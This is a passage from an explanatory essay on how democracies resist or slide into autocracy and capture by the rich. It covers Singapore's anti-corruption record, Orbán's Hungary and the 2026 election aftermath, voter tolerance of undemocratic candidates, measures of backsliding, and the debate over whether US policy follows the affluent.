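The bureau has pursued powerful people. In 1986 it investigated Teh Cheang Wan, the minister for national development, who killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. In October 2024 a court sentenced S. Iswaran, a former transport minister, to twelve months in prison for obstructing justice and accepting gifts such as tickets to musicals and the Singapore Grand Prix. The government also pays ministers very well to give them less reason to steal, and has tied their salaries to top private-sector earnings since 1994, but Iswaran took the gifts while earning such a salary.

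Laws and salaries don't explain why the leaders wanted honest government, since many autocrats have anti-corruption agencies and use them against rivals. China's campaign under Xi Jinping has punished millions of officials. Peter Lorentzen and Xi Lu (2018) found that it did go after corrupt officials, but that personal ties to Xi appeared to protect people, while ties to other top leaders did not. Singapore's bureau also answers to the prime minister. Since a constitutional change in 1991, its director can continue an inquiry with the president's consent if the prime minister refuses to allow it, though most presidents have been acceptable to the ruling party.

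Pressure from outside a country may help stop its rulers from serving themselves. wyclif suggests that autocrats can govern efficiently when they face external constraints, and gives Lee Kuan Yew as an example. Singapore, a small port without natural resources, depended on foreign companies, which could take their money elsewhere if officials demanded bribes. A ruler who lives off oil revenue doesn't face that pressure. Hong Kong's colonial governors also faced an external constraint, because they answered to elected ministers in London. They set up a powerful anti-corruption commission in 1974, after a police chief under investigation for his unexplained fortune fled to Britain and the public protested.

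Singapore's voters have some influence as well. In 2011 the ruling party's share of the vote fell to 60 per cent, its lowest since independence, after a campaign in which ministers' pay was a contentious issue. The government then cut the prime minister's salary by more than a third, to 2.2 million Singapore dollars a year. The party had kept nearly all the seats, but it had seen how many people were angry. Singapore's rulers have had to worry at least a little about being removed, so their example doesn't show that rulers whom nobody can remove will stay honest.

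Olson expected autocracies to fail at succession, but Singapore has not. Lee Kuan Yew handed power to Goh Chok Tong in 1990, Goh to Lee's son Lee Hsien Loong in 2004, and the younger Lee to Lawrence Wong in 2024, and the country remained among the least corrupt in the world throughout. But each successor had spent years in government under his predecessor, in a party that based its claim to rule partly on honesty. None of these handovers has shown what would happen if a corrupt leader took power. The anti-corruption bureau would then have to investigate its own superior, newspapers that the government has long kept in line would have to report the corruption, and voters would have to turn against the ruling party.

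## How do elected leaders become strongmen?

Singapore's safeguards against corruption have never been tested by a leader who wanted to remove them. Many democracies have had leaders who wanted to remove the rules that restrained them, and Plato thought such a leader would eventually succeed.

In Book VIII of *The Republic*, democracy is the last stage before tyranny. Socrates describes politicians who take money from the rich, keep most of it and give the rest to the people. When the rich resist, the politicians accuse them of plotting to set up an oligarchy, and the frightened people choose one man as their champion. He hints that he will cancel debts and share out land, and he exiles or kills his enemies. Then he asks for a bodyguard, which the people grant because they fear for his safety but not their own. Once he is secure, he starts wars so that people will need a leader, and taxes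 them until they are too busy earning a living to plot against him.

Around 560 BC, Peisistratus drove into the marketplace in Athens covered in wounds, which he had reportedly given himself. He persuaded the assembly to grant him a bodyguard and used it to seize the Acropolis.

Aristotle disagreed with Plato, arguing that democracies turn into oligarchies more often than into one-man rule. He also thought that popular leaders had made themselves tyrants mainly in earlier times, when the same men commanded the army. Switzerland and New Zealand have been democracies for more than a century without producing a tyrant, so Plato was wrong if he meant that democracy always leads to tyranny. He may have been right that conflict between rich and poor makes tyranny more likely. Eli Rau and Susan Stokes (2025) found that elected leaders were more likely to undermine democracy in countries with more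 unequal incomes.

### Power taken by lawful steps

During the Cold War, soldiers overthrew most of the democracies that collapsed. The political scientist Nancy Bermeo argued in 2016 that coups and blatant election fraud had become rarer, while a slower method, which she called executive aggrandizement, had become more common. An elected leader weakens the checks on the executive one at a time, making it harder for opponents to challenge what the leader wants. The leader does this mostly through votes in parliament, referendums and court rulings, and can claim a popular mandate for all of them.

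Leaders often start with the courts, because judges could strike down the later steps. In El Salvador, Nayib Bukele's party won a two-thirds majority in 2021, and on its first day the new assembly dismissed all five judges of the constitutional chamber. Their replacements ruled four months later that Bukele could run for a second consecutive term, which lawyers had long understood the constitution to forbid. He won about 85 per cent of the vote in 2024. In 2025 the assembly abolished presidential term limits.

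Lawful steps toward autocracy are hard to resist because none of them looks like the end of democracy. Everybody can see that tanks in the street call for immediate action, but few people will risk their jobs or safety over a change to judges' pensions. The legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele, who has studied Hungary for decades, adds that a government can defend each new rule by pointing to a respectable democracy that has the same one, even though the rules do harm in combination.

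In the earlier invented example of a defeated party considering a coup, accepting defeat was worth 8 points over two terms plus 6 times the party's chance of winning the next election, and a coup was worth 10. The party therefore does better to accept defeat as long as its chance of winning is above one in three. A government could cut that chance from 50 per cent to 35 per cent in small steps without ever giving its opponents a reason to fight.

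### Hungary under Orbán

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 53 per cent of the vote in Hungary in 2010. That gave it 68 per cent of the seats, enough to rewrite the constitution without other parties' votes.

The new parliament changed how it nominated constitutional judges so that Fidesz no longer needed another party's agreement, and enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15. When the court struck down a retroactive tax, parliament took away most of its power to review budget laws. In 2011 Fidesz passed a new constitution with only its own side's votes. It also lowered the retirement age for ordinary judges from 70 to 62, which pushed out about a tenth of them, including many who ran courts. The European Union's top court ruled against the change in 2012, but by then the government had filled many of the senior posts.

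András Baka, the president of the Supreme Court, called the lower retirement age a purge, according to the Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK (2026). Parliament then reorganised the court and required its president to have served at least five years as a judge in Hungary. According to Human Rights House, a network of rights groups, this excluded Baka, who had spent most of his judicial career at the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. He lost his post three and a half years early. The Strasbourg court later found that Hungary had violated his rights (Hungarian Helsinki Committee, *Early removal of Hungarian Supreme Court president violates Convention*), but he did not get the job back.

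Fidesz also replaced the members of the national election commission before their terms had ended, and appointed every member of a new media council to nine-year terms. Its allies bought up much of the private press. A new election law cut parliament from 386 seats to 199, redrew the districts and abolished the second round of voting, in which divided opposition parties could unite behind one candidate. The law also added the surplus votes of winning candidates to their party's total in the national count that fills the remaining seats. If a candidate wins a district by 30,000 votes to 20,000, for example, the party gets 9,999 extra votes. In 2014 Fidesz won 45 per cent of the vote, eight points less than in 2010, and still took two-thirds of the seats.

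Observers found little outright fraud in these elections, and Fidesz won again in 2018 and 2022. From 2020 the government repeatedly extended a state of emergency that let it make law by decree.

### The election of April 2026 and afterwards

The election law worked against Orbán when his opponents united. Péter Magyar, who had belonged to Fidesz's inner circle until 2024, led a new party called Tisza and drew in most of the opposition's voters. In the election on 12 April 2026, turnout reached 79 per cent, and Tisza won 141 of the 199 seats to Fidesz's 52. Orbán conceded that night, calling the result "painful for us, but clear", according to RFE/RL's *Hungarian Opposition Leader Magyar Scores Landslide Win To Oust Orban*.

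The constitutional scholar Sadurski (2026), in *Special Feature*, points out that the result of Hungary's 2026 election was almost a mirror image of the 2022 result. Fidesz won 67.8 per cent of the seats with 54 per cent of the vote in 2022, and Tisza won 70 per cent of the seats with the same share of the vote in 2026. Magyar therefore gained the same power that Orbán had used to rewrite the constitution without votes from other parties.

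He used it quickly, and in June parliament voted 135 to 50 to limit prime ministers to eight years in office. OSW, a Polish research institute, explains in *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026) that the limit counts years already served, so it bars Orbán from returning. Magyar argued that unlimited tenure lets leaders concentrate power, and Fidesz replied that a limit restricts the popular will, according to the South China Morning Post's *Hungarian parliament rules out Orban return with 8-year limit for PMs* (2026).

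In July parliament passed a wider package, the 17th amendment to the constitution, which ended President Tamás Sulyok's term early and made constitutional judges retire at 70. Sulyok, whom the Fidesz majority had elected in 2024, had refused to resign and called the move unconstitutional (Euronews, 2026), but he signed the amendment and left office. On 11 August parliament elected Baka as the new president with 140 votes. Baka promised to represent minority as well as majority views and to protect checks and balances (Xinhua, *Andras Baka elected as Hungary's new president*, 2026).

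Magyar's supporters have a serious argument, because Fidesz had filled the offices meant to check the government, often for terms longer than parliament's, and those officials could have blocked a government that had just won a record number of votes. RTHK reports that Baka made this argument about the presidency, saying Orbán's side appointed such officials "to ensure the political survival of the former system".

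Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) accepts that the new government had a mandate to repair the damage but objects to how it did so. The constitution already provided for impeaching a president through the Constitutional Court, but the government changed the constitution instead and gave the public five days to comment. Human Rights Watch also compares the new retirement age for constitutional judges to the one Fidesz used in 2011. Baka lost his earlier post because a new majority rewrote the rules of his office, and the post he holds now fell vacant in much the same way.

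The term limit for prime ministers also applies to Magyar, so it restrains the present government even though parliament aimed it at Orbán. But replacing the president and some constitutional judges removes people who might have restrained him. That may be justified if they were there to protect Fidesz, but any new majority could say the same about officials it dislikes.

The Constitutional Court rejected all the opposition's challenges on 17 August (ta3, *Maďarský ústavný súd dal za pravdu vláde*, 2026). Fidesz has taken its complaints to the Venice Commission, a body of constitutional lawyers that advises the Council of Europe. In October it told the commission's delegation that the amendment had ended the terms of the president and five constitutional judges (Ancsy, *A Fidesz-frakció a Velencei Bizottság delegációjával találkozott Budapesten*, 2026). The commission plans to adopt its opinion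 on 11 and 12 December and will also answer the government's questions about writing a new constitution (Sereg, *Egyre több a kérdőjel Sulyok Tamás ügyében, a kormány lépése is bekavart*, 2026). The future of the winner's bonus may matter more than any of the dismissals, because a party that gives up its own advantage is easier to remove.

### Why voters allow it

Most people in democracies tell pollsters that they support democracy, yet some of them re-elect leaders who are dismantling it. Milan Svolik, a political scientist at Yale, argues that voters can do this knowingly and still value democracy, because they also care about issues such as taxes, immigration and abortion. A voter backs an undemocratic candidate when the gain in policy matters more to them than the loss of democracy.

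Suppose we place voters and candidates on a scale from 0 (far left) to 10 (far right), and each voter prefers the nearer candidate. The right-wing candidate promises to ignore court rulings. Every voter dislikes this and takes 3 points off that candidate's score. The table shows how much closer each voter on the right is to the right-wing candidate than to the left-wing one.

| Voter's position | Policy gain if the candidates stand at 2 and 8 | Policy gain if the candidates stand at 4 and 6 |
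|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 4 | 2 |
| 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 9 | 6 | 2 |
| 10 | 6 | 2 |

When the candidates are far apart, only the voter at 6 deserts the right-wing candidate, because the other four gain more than 3 points from the candidate's policies. When the candidates are close together, all five desert. The voters value democracy equally in both cases, but they would give up more on policy to defend it when the candidates are far apart.

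On this account, voters in the middle are the main protection against strongmen because they lose the least by switching sides. If there are plenty of them, enough will switch that the candidate in the example loses the election. But if most voters have moved to the two ends of the political spectrum, the candidate loses very few votes, and rigged districts or a compliant press may more than make up for them.

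Matthew Graham and Svolik tested this in *Democracy in America?* (2020). They asked a representative sample of about 1,700 Americans to choose between pairs of invented candidates for a state legislature. Each candidate had a randomly assigned party, background and set of positions on economic and social policy. In some pairs, one candidate also took an undemocratic position, such as closing polling stations in areas that supported the other party, ignoring rulings by judges the other party had appointed, or prosecuting journalists. Because the other details were random, any average difference in support between candidates with and without such a position had to come from the position itself.

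Undemocratic candidates lost about 11.7 per cent of their vote share, but that figure includes pairs that seldom occur in real elections, such as two candidates from the same party. When Graham and Svolik looked only at realistic combinations of party and policy, the loss fell to 3.5 per cent, which is too small to change the result in most American districts. Supporters of both parties were more forgiving of their own party's candidates. Moderates punished undemocratic candidates more than strong partisans did, as Svolik's account predicts.

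Graham and Svolik also studied a real election, because invented candidates are a weak test of how people vote. The day before Montana's 2017 special election for Congress, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter. Many people had already voted by post, and the others voted knowing about the assault. Comparing the two groups suggested that Gianforte lost support mainly in politically moderate precincts, though he still won the election.

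Later experiments elsewhere have mostly found that voters punish undemocratic candidates only slightly, but some of the results qualify Svolik's explanation. Svolik and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in seven European countries, including Germany, Poland, Serbia and Sweden. Voters for right-wing nationalist parties and people with little interest in politics were the most tolerant of undemocratic candidates. The theory doesn't easily explain the uninterested group, because people with weak political views have little to gain on policy by giving up democracy.

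Suthan Krishnarajan (2023) questioned whether voters knowingly trade democracy for policies they like. In experiments in the United States and 22 other democracies, people tended to judge the same conduct as more democratic when it served policies they liked. If that is right, many of Orbán's voters thought Hungary was democratic. Natasha Wunsch, Marc Jacob and Laurenz Derksen found something similar in Poland, where people whose idea of democracy included independent courts punished violations of democratic rules more than people who thought the majority should get its way.

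Telling voters that a leader is undemocratic could work on people who have not noticed, but it is pointless if they know and have decided that what they get in return is worth it. Either way, a few voters changing sides can decide a close election. In the American elections of 2022, Republican candidates for statewide office who denied that Joe Biden had won in 2020 did two or three points worse than other Republicans, according to Janet Malzahn and Andrew Hall. Some of them lost close races for offices that would have run the next election.

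### How common it is now

Autocratization is a sustained decline in a country's democratic qualities. The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) uses a statistical model to combine expert ratings into scores from 0 to 1. In its researchers' dataset of autocratization, an episode begins when a country's electoral democracy score falls by at least 0.01 in a year, but it counts only if the total fall reaches 0.1, which excludes small fluctuations. By this definition, autocracies can also autocratize by becoming more repressive.

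V-Dem's *Democratic Backsliding Reaches Western Democracies, with U.S. Decline “Unprecedented”* (2026) found that nearly a quarter of the world's countries, including Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States, were becoming more autocratic in 2025, while 18 countries were becoming more democratic. Two other regular surveys are International IDEA's *Global Democracy Report* (2026), from an intergovernmental institute in Stockholm, and Freedom House's *The Growing Shadow of Autocracy* (2026), from an American non-profit group that scores political rights and civil liberties.

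| | What counts as getting worse | How many countries | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem | Sustained decline in democratic qualities | Nearly a quarter in 2025 | Liberal democracy score fell 24% in a year, and its rank fell from 20th to 51st |
| International IDEA | Decline on at least one key indicator | About 57% between 2020 and 2025 | Nearly half of 30 indicators at their lowest since 1975 |
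| Freedom House | Lower score for rights and liberties | 54 in 2025, while 35 improved | Lost 3 points out of 100 |

Estimates of how many countries are in trouble differ mostly because the definitions differ. A country that improves on five of International IDEA's indicators and slips on one still counts towards the 57 per cent. The preface to International IDEA's *The Global State of Democracy 2026* (2026) says that 81 per cent of all readings did not change, and calls this "a story of stagnation, not transformation". All three organisations still agree on the direction, and Freedom House has now recorded twenty consecutive years of decline.

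They differ more over the United States. V-Dem's press release describes a faster deterioration than in any other democracy in modern times, while Freedom House lowered its score from 84 to 81. The two scales measure different things. Freedom House's total includes many freedoms that a president can hardly affect in a year, such as whom people may marry and where they may live. V-Dem's liberal democracy index gives much more weight to whether courts and the legislature restrain the executive, and its experts thought those restraints had weakened sharply. V-Dem rates election quality only in national election years, so its 2025 figure does not include any change in that quality.

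### Are the experts too gloomy?

Andrew Little and Anne Meng (2024) asked whether democracy is really declining worldwide or whether the experts who score countries have become harsher. If the many news stories about dying democracies had made experts harsher, scores would fall even if nothing else changed. Little and Meng therefore collected measures that involve less judgement, such as how often governments lose elections and by how much, whether leaders evade term limits, and how many journalists governments jail. On average, these had changed little in the previous decade. They did not deny that some countries had become much less democratic, but they doubted that the world as a whole had.

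V-Dem's researchers, led by Carl Henrik Knutsen, replied that they had checked whether their experts were becoming harsher and found little evidence of it. They also argued that the objective measures mainly cover elections, whereas the expert ratings have fallen most for things like freedom of expression. Michael Miller similarly objected that election defeats and vote shares are a poor way to tell a healthy democracy from a declining one.

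Hungary shows what each method misses. Fidesz won four elections in a row between 2010 and 2022, but long winning streaks also happen in healthy democracies such as Sweden, where the Social Democrats governed without a break for four decades. Counting victories can't distinguish the two countries, but experts who knew about Hungary's courts and election law could. V-Dem had classed Hungary since 2018 as an electoral autocracy, a country that holds elections without fair competition. Then Hungarians voted Orbán out, and he conceded the same night. If an autocracy is a country where voters can't remove the ruler, the label was wrong, but his defeat doesn't show that the election rules were fair.

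The evidence that democracy has declined in some large countries, including the United States, Turkey and India, is strong by every method. The trend in the worldwide average is less certain. International IDEA's agreement with V-Dem is weaker evidence than it seems, because the institute takes many of its figures from V-Dem's expert ratings.

### How often democracies recover

Estimates of how often countries recover from autocratization range from one in five to nearly three in four, depending on what researchers count. Vanessa Boese and colleagues (2021) found that only about one in five of the democracies that had begun to autocratize since 1900 avoided becoming autocracies. Marina Nord and colleagues (2025) counted turns back towards democracy, including those that came after democracy had broken down and those in countries that were never very democratic. By this measure, 52 per cent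 of all episodes of autocratization ended in a reversal, as did 73 per cent of those in the past thirty years. Nine in ten of the reversals restored the earlier level of democracy or improved on it.

So a democracy that starts to decline will probably break down, but it has a good chance of recovering. However, in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (2025), Matías Bianchi, Nic Cheeseman and Jennifer Cyr found that most recoveries since the mid-1990s gave way to a new decline within about five years.

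In recent years, elections have stopped the drift toward autocracy more often than anything else has. Jair Bolsonaro lost Brazil's 2022 presidential election by less than two percentage points. The electoral court then barred him from office until 2030, and in 2025 the Supreme Court sentenced him to 27 years in prison for plotting a coup. Poland's Law and Justice party took control of the Constitutional Tribunal and much of state broadcasting after 2015, but it lost its majority in 2023, when turnout reached 74 per cent, a record at the time.

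Poland and Hungary show two ways a recovery can go wrong. The new Polish government lacked the votes to change the constitution or override a veto, and presidents allied with the old ruling party blocked much of its programme to restore the courts. In Hungary, Magyar has the votes to do nearly anything he likes, so he doesn't have to compromise with the side that lost.

Courts and legislators can also stop a leader before an election does. In 2010 Colombia's Constitutional Court rejected a referendum that would have let Álvaro Uribe, a very popular president, seek a third term, and he stepped down. When President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on 3 December 2024, legislators climbed fences to get into the National Assembly and voted it down within hours. The Constitutional Court removed him from office four months later.

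The opposition's choices also matter. The political scientist Laura Gamboa compared Colombia with Venezuela, where Hugo Chávez began with similar ambitions. Uribe's opponents stayed in Congress and the courts, where they slowed his measures and preserved the institutions that eventually stopped him. Chávez's opponents backed a failed coup in 2002, organised a strike that shut down the oil industry, and boycotted the legislative elections of 2005. The coup gave Chávez a reason to purge the army, the strike gave him a reason to purge the state oil company, and the boycott gave his allies every seat in the legislature. The two countries differed in other ways, including Venezuela's oil money, but her comparison fits Przeworski's point that losers do better to wait while they can still win.

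### One-man rule without elections

Rule by a few can also turn into one-man rule. Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) explains how. A dictator starts out sharing power with allies, who can threaten to overthrow him if he takes more than his share. But the allies can't see everything he does, and a failed coup is usually fatal for the people who attempt it. So they have reason to let small violations pass, as voters do, and he uses each one to replace another ally with someone who owes him their position. If this goes on long enough, nobody can threaten him.

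The allies' threat to remove the leader is credible while it lasts. Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by irregular means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed about two-thirds of them, and popular uprisings only about one in ten.

Soldiers are not much better than politicians at sharing power. The four commanders who overthrew Chile's elected government in 1973 talked of rotating the leadership among themselves. Augusto Pinochet, the head of the army, kept it, and in 1978 he forced out the air force commander, who had opposed him. But he never gained complete control of the junta. When he lost a 1988 plebiscite on extending his rule, he asked the other commanders for emergency powers, and they refused. Chile elected a new president the following year.

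Strongman rule seems to be growing more common. Erica Frantz, Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Joseph Wright estimated that one person dominated 23 per cent of autocracies in 1988 and about 40 per cent in the 2010s.

China's Communist Party had tried harder than most to prevent this. After Mao died, Deng Xiaoping blamed the disasters of Mao's rule partly on concentrated power and on leaders staying in office for life. The 1982 constitution limited the president to two consecutive five-year terms. By custom, top party leaders also retired at a set age and handed over to successors their colleagues had agreed on years earlier. Hu Jintao gave up the party leadership in 2012 and the presidency in 2013, after about ten years, without being purged.

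His successor, Xi Jinping, used an anti-corruption campaign to bring down powerful rivals and declined to promote an obvious heir in 2017. On 11 March 2018 the National People's Congress abolished the limit on presidential terms by 2,958 votes to two, with three abstentions. Xi took a third term as party leader in 2022 and as president in 2023.

Supporters of removing China's presidential term limit pointed out that the presidency is largely ceremonial. Real power lies in leading the party and the armed forces, posts that the constitution had never limited, so the amendment only made the rules for all three consistent. That is accurate, but the party could have done the same by limiting the other two. The term limit had also set a public date by which a leader was supposed to leave, and without it Xi's colleagues lost an obvious occasion to agree that his time was up.

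Hungary's parliament changed the country's constitution just as easily in 2011, also with one party's votes. But Orbán's opponents could keep organising, and they beat him fifteen years later. In China, only colleagues whose careers Xi controlled could have stopped him, and censors removed online criticism of China's constitutional change, including the phrase "I don't agree".

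## Can money and media capture a democracy?

People in China know that the government censors them. In a democracy, a small group might get its way less visibly, by paying for politicians' campaigns or owning the media that report on them, while elections go on as usual. Critics have argued for more than a century that most democracies work like this.

The sociologist Robert Michels thought that large organisations inevitably come to be ruled by a few, which he called the iron law of oligarchy. His book *Political Parties* (1911) drew mainly on the German Social Democrats, a party devoted to equality whose leaders nevertheless ran it much as they liked. Thousands of members cannot draft a law or negotiate with employers, so a party hires full-time officials. The officials gain skills the members lack, edit the party newspaper and control the money, and most members are content to let them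 run the party. Leaders who used to be workers do not want to go back to the factory, so they put protecting the organisation and their jobs ahead of its aims.

Michels's iron law of oligarchy has at least one well-known exception. In *Union Democracy* (1956), Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman described the American printers' union, where two permanent parties competed for office and regularly voted each other out. Michels also proved less than he claimed. He showed that leaders have more power than members, which is true under any elected government. But a group of leaders is an oligarchy only if the members can't remove them.

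*Oligarchy* (2011), by the Northwestern University political scientist Jeffrey Winters, defines oligarchs as people with fortunes large enough to give them political power, which they mostly use to keep those fortunes. In a country like the United States, the state protects their property, so they don't need to govern or keep private armies. They pay lawyers, accountants and lobbyists to keep their taxes low. Winters thinks this is compatible with democracy, since voters can freely decide about abortion or war while a rich minority defends its income. After Suharto fell in 1998, Indonesia held free elections, and some of the men who had grown rich under him went on to lead parties and own television stations.

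Winters uses "oligarchy" for a kind of power that can exist under any system of government. Whether that power can turn a democracy into rule by a few depends on how far rich people can shape laws, elections and the news.

### Whose opinions become law?

The best-known evidence on laws comes from *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They used 1,779 questions from national surveys between 1981 and 2002, each asking whether people favoured a particular change in government policy. For each question, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and people who earn more than 90 per cent of the population. They also recorded the positions of 43 powerful interest groups and checked whether the government made the change within four years, which it did in about a third of cases.

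They then used regression, a statistical method, to estimate how much one group's support raises the chance of a change when the other groups' support stays the same. A larger estimate means more apparent influence.

| | Considered alone | Considered together |
|---|---|---|
| People on middle incomes | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| People at the 90th percentile | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

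People on middle incomes seem to influence policy when considered alone, but their influence almost vanishes once the analysis accounts for richer people and organised interests. Gilens and Page concluded that ordinary citizens get the policies they want only when one of those groups wants them too, and that "America's claims to being a democratic society are seriously threatened". Journalists went further and reported that the United States was an oligarchy.

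People at the 90th percentile are not oligarchs in Winters's sense. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, points out that a family at that level earned about $155,000 in 2022, roughly the combined pay of two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California. The very rich are too few to show up in ordinary surveys, and they may want quite different things. When Page, Larry Bartels and Jason Seawright interviewed 83 wealthy people around Chicago, 40 per cent wanted a minimum wage high enough to keep a full-time worker's family out of poverty, against 78 per cent of the general public. Gilens and Page suspected that multimillionaires were behind much of the influence they had found, but could not show this with their data.

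### How often the middle loses

*When do the rich win*, by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, took a simpler approach to the same data and counted how often each group got its way. The middle class and the rich agreed more than 90 per cent of the time. When they disagreed, the rich won 53 per cent of the time. According to Reason's *No, the U.S. Is Not an Oligarchy*, Branham counted 87 wins for the middle class in 185 disagreements and said the gap was not statistically significant. Settling each disagreement by coin toss would produce a gap at least that large nearly half the time.

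The count probably overstates the middle's influence a little. Most proposals fail no matter who supports them, and Bashir (2015), who counted the same 185 cases, found that middle-income people were more often the ones opposing change. Suppose they opposed change in 60 of 100 disagreements and the government adopted a third of all proposals at random. They would win 40 of the 60 they opposed and about 13 of the 40 they supported, for a total of 53. If they won only 47, something would be working against them, though not very strongly.

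Enns made a similar argument, that people on middle incomes should be about as satisfied with government policy as the affluent. Gilens (2015), in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, replied that this is not enough for a democracy. If the government listens only to the affluent, everyone else gets what they want only while their opinions happen to match those of the affluent. The same complaint applies to the kind mayor, whose subjects may do well but have no control over whether they do. Gilens also reported that affluent people were twice as likely as those on middle incomes to see the policies they strongly favoured adopted. Enns, in *Reconsidering the Middle*, answered that this figure came from only 5.1 per cent of the data, and that closing the gap would have changed about 20 of some 1,800 policies.

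The dispute is therefore about influence, which is much harder to measure than wins. The opinions of the middle and the affluent are so alike, with a correlation of 0.94 where 1 means they move in perfect step, that it is hard to separate their effects. Bashir tested the method on invented data in which the government responded to the middle about half as much as to the affluent. In more than a fifth of the trials, the middle's estimated influence was still essentially zero. Gilens replied in 2016 that the criticism was misplaced. Similar opinions make an estimate of each group's influence less certain but don't in themselves push it down, so the simulation is better evidence that the finding of no influence could be due to chance than that it is wrong. James Stimson raised a problem that would push down the estimate for the middle. Richer people know more about politics, so surveys measure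 their opinions more accurately, and regression tends to attribute more influence to the group whose opinions are measured best.

### A paradox in the data

Gilens had tried another solution to the problem in his book *Affluence and Influence* (2012). He looked only at proposals where support among rich and poor people differed by more than ten points, and found that policy reflected the preferences of the rich but not those of the poor. Enns argued in 2026 that selecting proposals this way creates a false result. An invented example with four proposals shows how.

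| Proposal | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 50% | 35% |
| B | 50% | 80% | 45% |
| C | 50% | 20% | 25% |
| D | 80% | 50% | 35% |

Across all four, support among the poor seems to make no difference. The chance of adoption averages 35 per cent whether a fifth, half or four-fifths of them are in favour. Support among the affluent seems to make a big difference, since the chance rises from 25 to 35 to 45 per cent as their support grows.

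The affluent like proposals A and B better than the poor do, while the poor like C and D better than the affluent do. Within each pair, the proposal with more support among the poor has a ten-point higher chance of adoption. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each group disappears when the groups are combined. When Enns allowed for it in the real data, the estimated influence of the poor rose from 0.02 to 0.33, and that of the affluent fell from 0.46 to 0.31.

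But this doesn't show that the government listens to the poor. In the example, support among the affluent also rises by 30 points in each pair, so the same figures would appear if politicians cared only about the affluent. Enns ran simulations in which only one group had any influence, and the corrected method wrongly showed influence for both. Enns concludes that these data cannot show whether policy ignores people on low and middle incomes. The data can be used to compare the public as a whole with interest groups, and Enns found that policy followed public opinion at least as closely as it followed the positions of business groups.

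The statistician Gelman (2026), in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated”*, asked Enns whether the correction changes the political conclusion. Even in the corrected analysis, a proposal is more likely to pass if the affluent like it more than the poor do. Enns doubts that this is an advantage for the affluent. In 1986, only 17 per cent of the affluent and 6 per cent of the poor wanted to cut Medicare, the health programme for older people, so a better chance of passing would have pleased few people in either group. Enns suggests that politicians, lobbies or the very rich may help such proposals pass. If so, the capture is by people the surveys never reached, and it would be worse than what Gilens and Page described.

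### The same tilt in Europe

If campaign money were the main reason American policy favours the rich, policy should favour them less in countries where campaigns are cheap. *The Rich Have a Slight Edge* (Persson and Sundell, 2023) examined about 3,000 proposals in 30 European countries between 1978 and 2017. On average, 57.1 per cent of people in the richest fifth got the result they wanted, against 55.1 per cent of the middle fifth and 53.7 per cent of the poorest. The gap is small, but it appeared in almost every country and in 92 per cent of years. It was no smaller in countries with less inequality, stronger unions, higher turnout or stricter rules on disclosing donations.

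Mathisen, Schakel and colleagues found in *Unequal Responsiveness and Government Partisanship in Northwest Europe* that policy tilted more strongly towards high earners in Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden than in the United States. The tilt was weaker under left-leaning governments in those three countries, but in Norway it appeared stronger under them. Part of this work relies on the method that Enns criticises.

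Estimates of how unequally governments represent rich and poor depend heavily on the researchers' method. In *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness*, Elkjær and Klitgaard reviewed 1,163 estimates from 25 studies. The rich appeared better represented than the poor in about two-thirds of comparisons. But the most extreme result, in which policy follows the rich and moves against the poor, had a 59 per cent chance of appearing when researchers put several income groups into one model, and 8 per cent when they analysed each group separately. It would be odd for policy to move against the poor so often, because rich and poor mostly agree.

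The European results make it unlikely that campaign donations explain most of affluent people's advantage. Other possible explanations are that better-off people follow politics more closely and vote more often, and that nearly all legislators are well off. Nicholas Carnes calculated that about half of Americans have working-class jobs, but only around 2 per cent of members of Congress came from such jobs. The very rich could still have a separate and larger influence, which could differ a lot between countries.

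### What campaign money buys

American campaigns are by far the most expensive in the world. For 2025 and 2026, one person could legally give a candidate at most $3,500 per election. But since court rulings in 2010, groups known as super PACs have been able to raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with the candidate. The advertising tracker AdImpact forecast that political advertising for the 2026 midterm elections would cost $10.8 billion, more than in any previous midterms and about $45 for every eligible voter. Much of the money in American campaigns comes from very few people. Adam Bonica and colleagues estimated that the top 0.01 per cent of American adults gave more than 40 per cent of campaign contributions in 2012, up from 10 to 15 per cent in the 1980s.

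Donors seem to get more attention from Congress. In an experiment published in 2016, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with a political organisation that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members. The visitors were all campaign donors, but the organisation told only some of the offices this, chosen at random, and told the others that they were local constituents. Members of Congress and senior staff made themselves available three to four times as often when they were told the visitors were donors. The experiment did not test whether the meetings changed any votes. Still, a legislator who meets mostly donors will hear mostly about donors' problems, which is how Mill thought Parliament came to misunderstand strikes.

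Spending money on persuasion is less effective than campaigns hope. Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments on canvassing, phone calls, mail and advertising, nine of them their own. Their best estimate was that these methods have no effect on whom people vote for in American general elections. Most voters already know which party they prefer, and when campaigns did persuade people early on, the effect had worn off by election day. Contact worked better in primaries and referendums, where voters can't rely on party labels. Other research finds that television advertising makes more difference in races for lesser offices, where voters know little about the candidates.

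Big spenders lose fairly often. Elon Musk and groups he funded spent more than $20 million on a Wisconsin Supreme Court race in 2025, and their candidate lost by ten points. Gelman mentions Andrew Cuomo, who lost that year's New York mayoral election despite support from some very rich people.

Money can matter without changing many votes, though, because candidates need it before voters pay them any attention. Suppose that most people in the reservoir town cannot afford to run for council and that only the six rich families give to campaigns. If all six own land in the lower valley, they can refuse to fund anyone who would flood it. The townspeople then choose freely between the upper valley and the middle one. Even if the advertisements sway no one and every vote counts equally, the families have decided part of the question in advance, as the clerk can by arranging the order of the votes.

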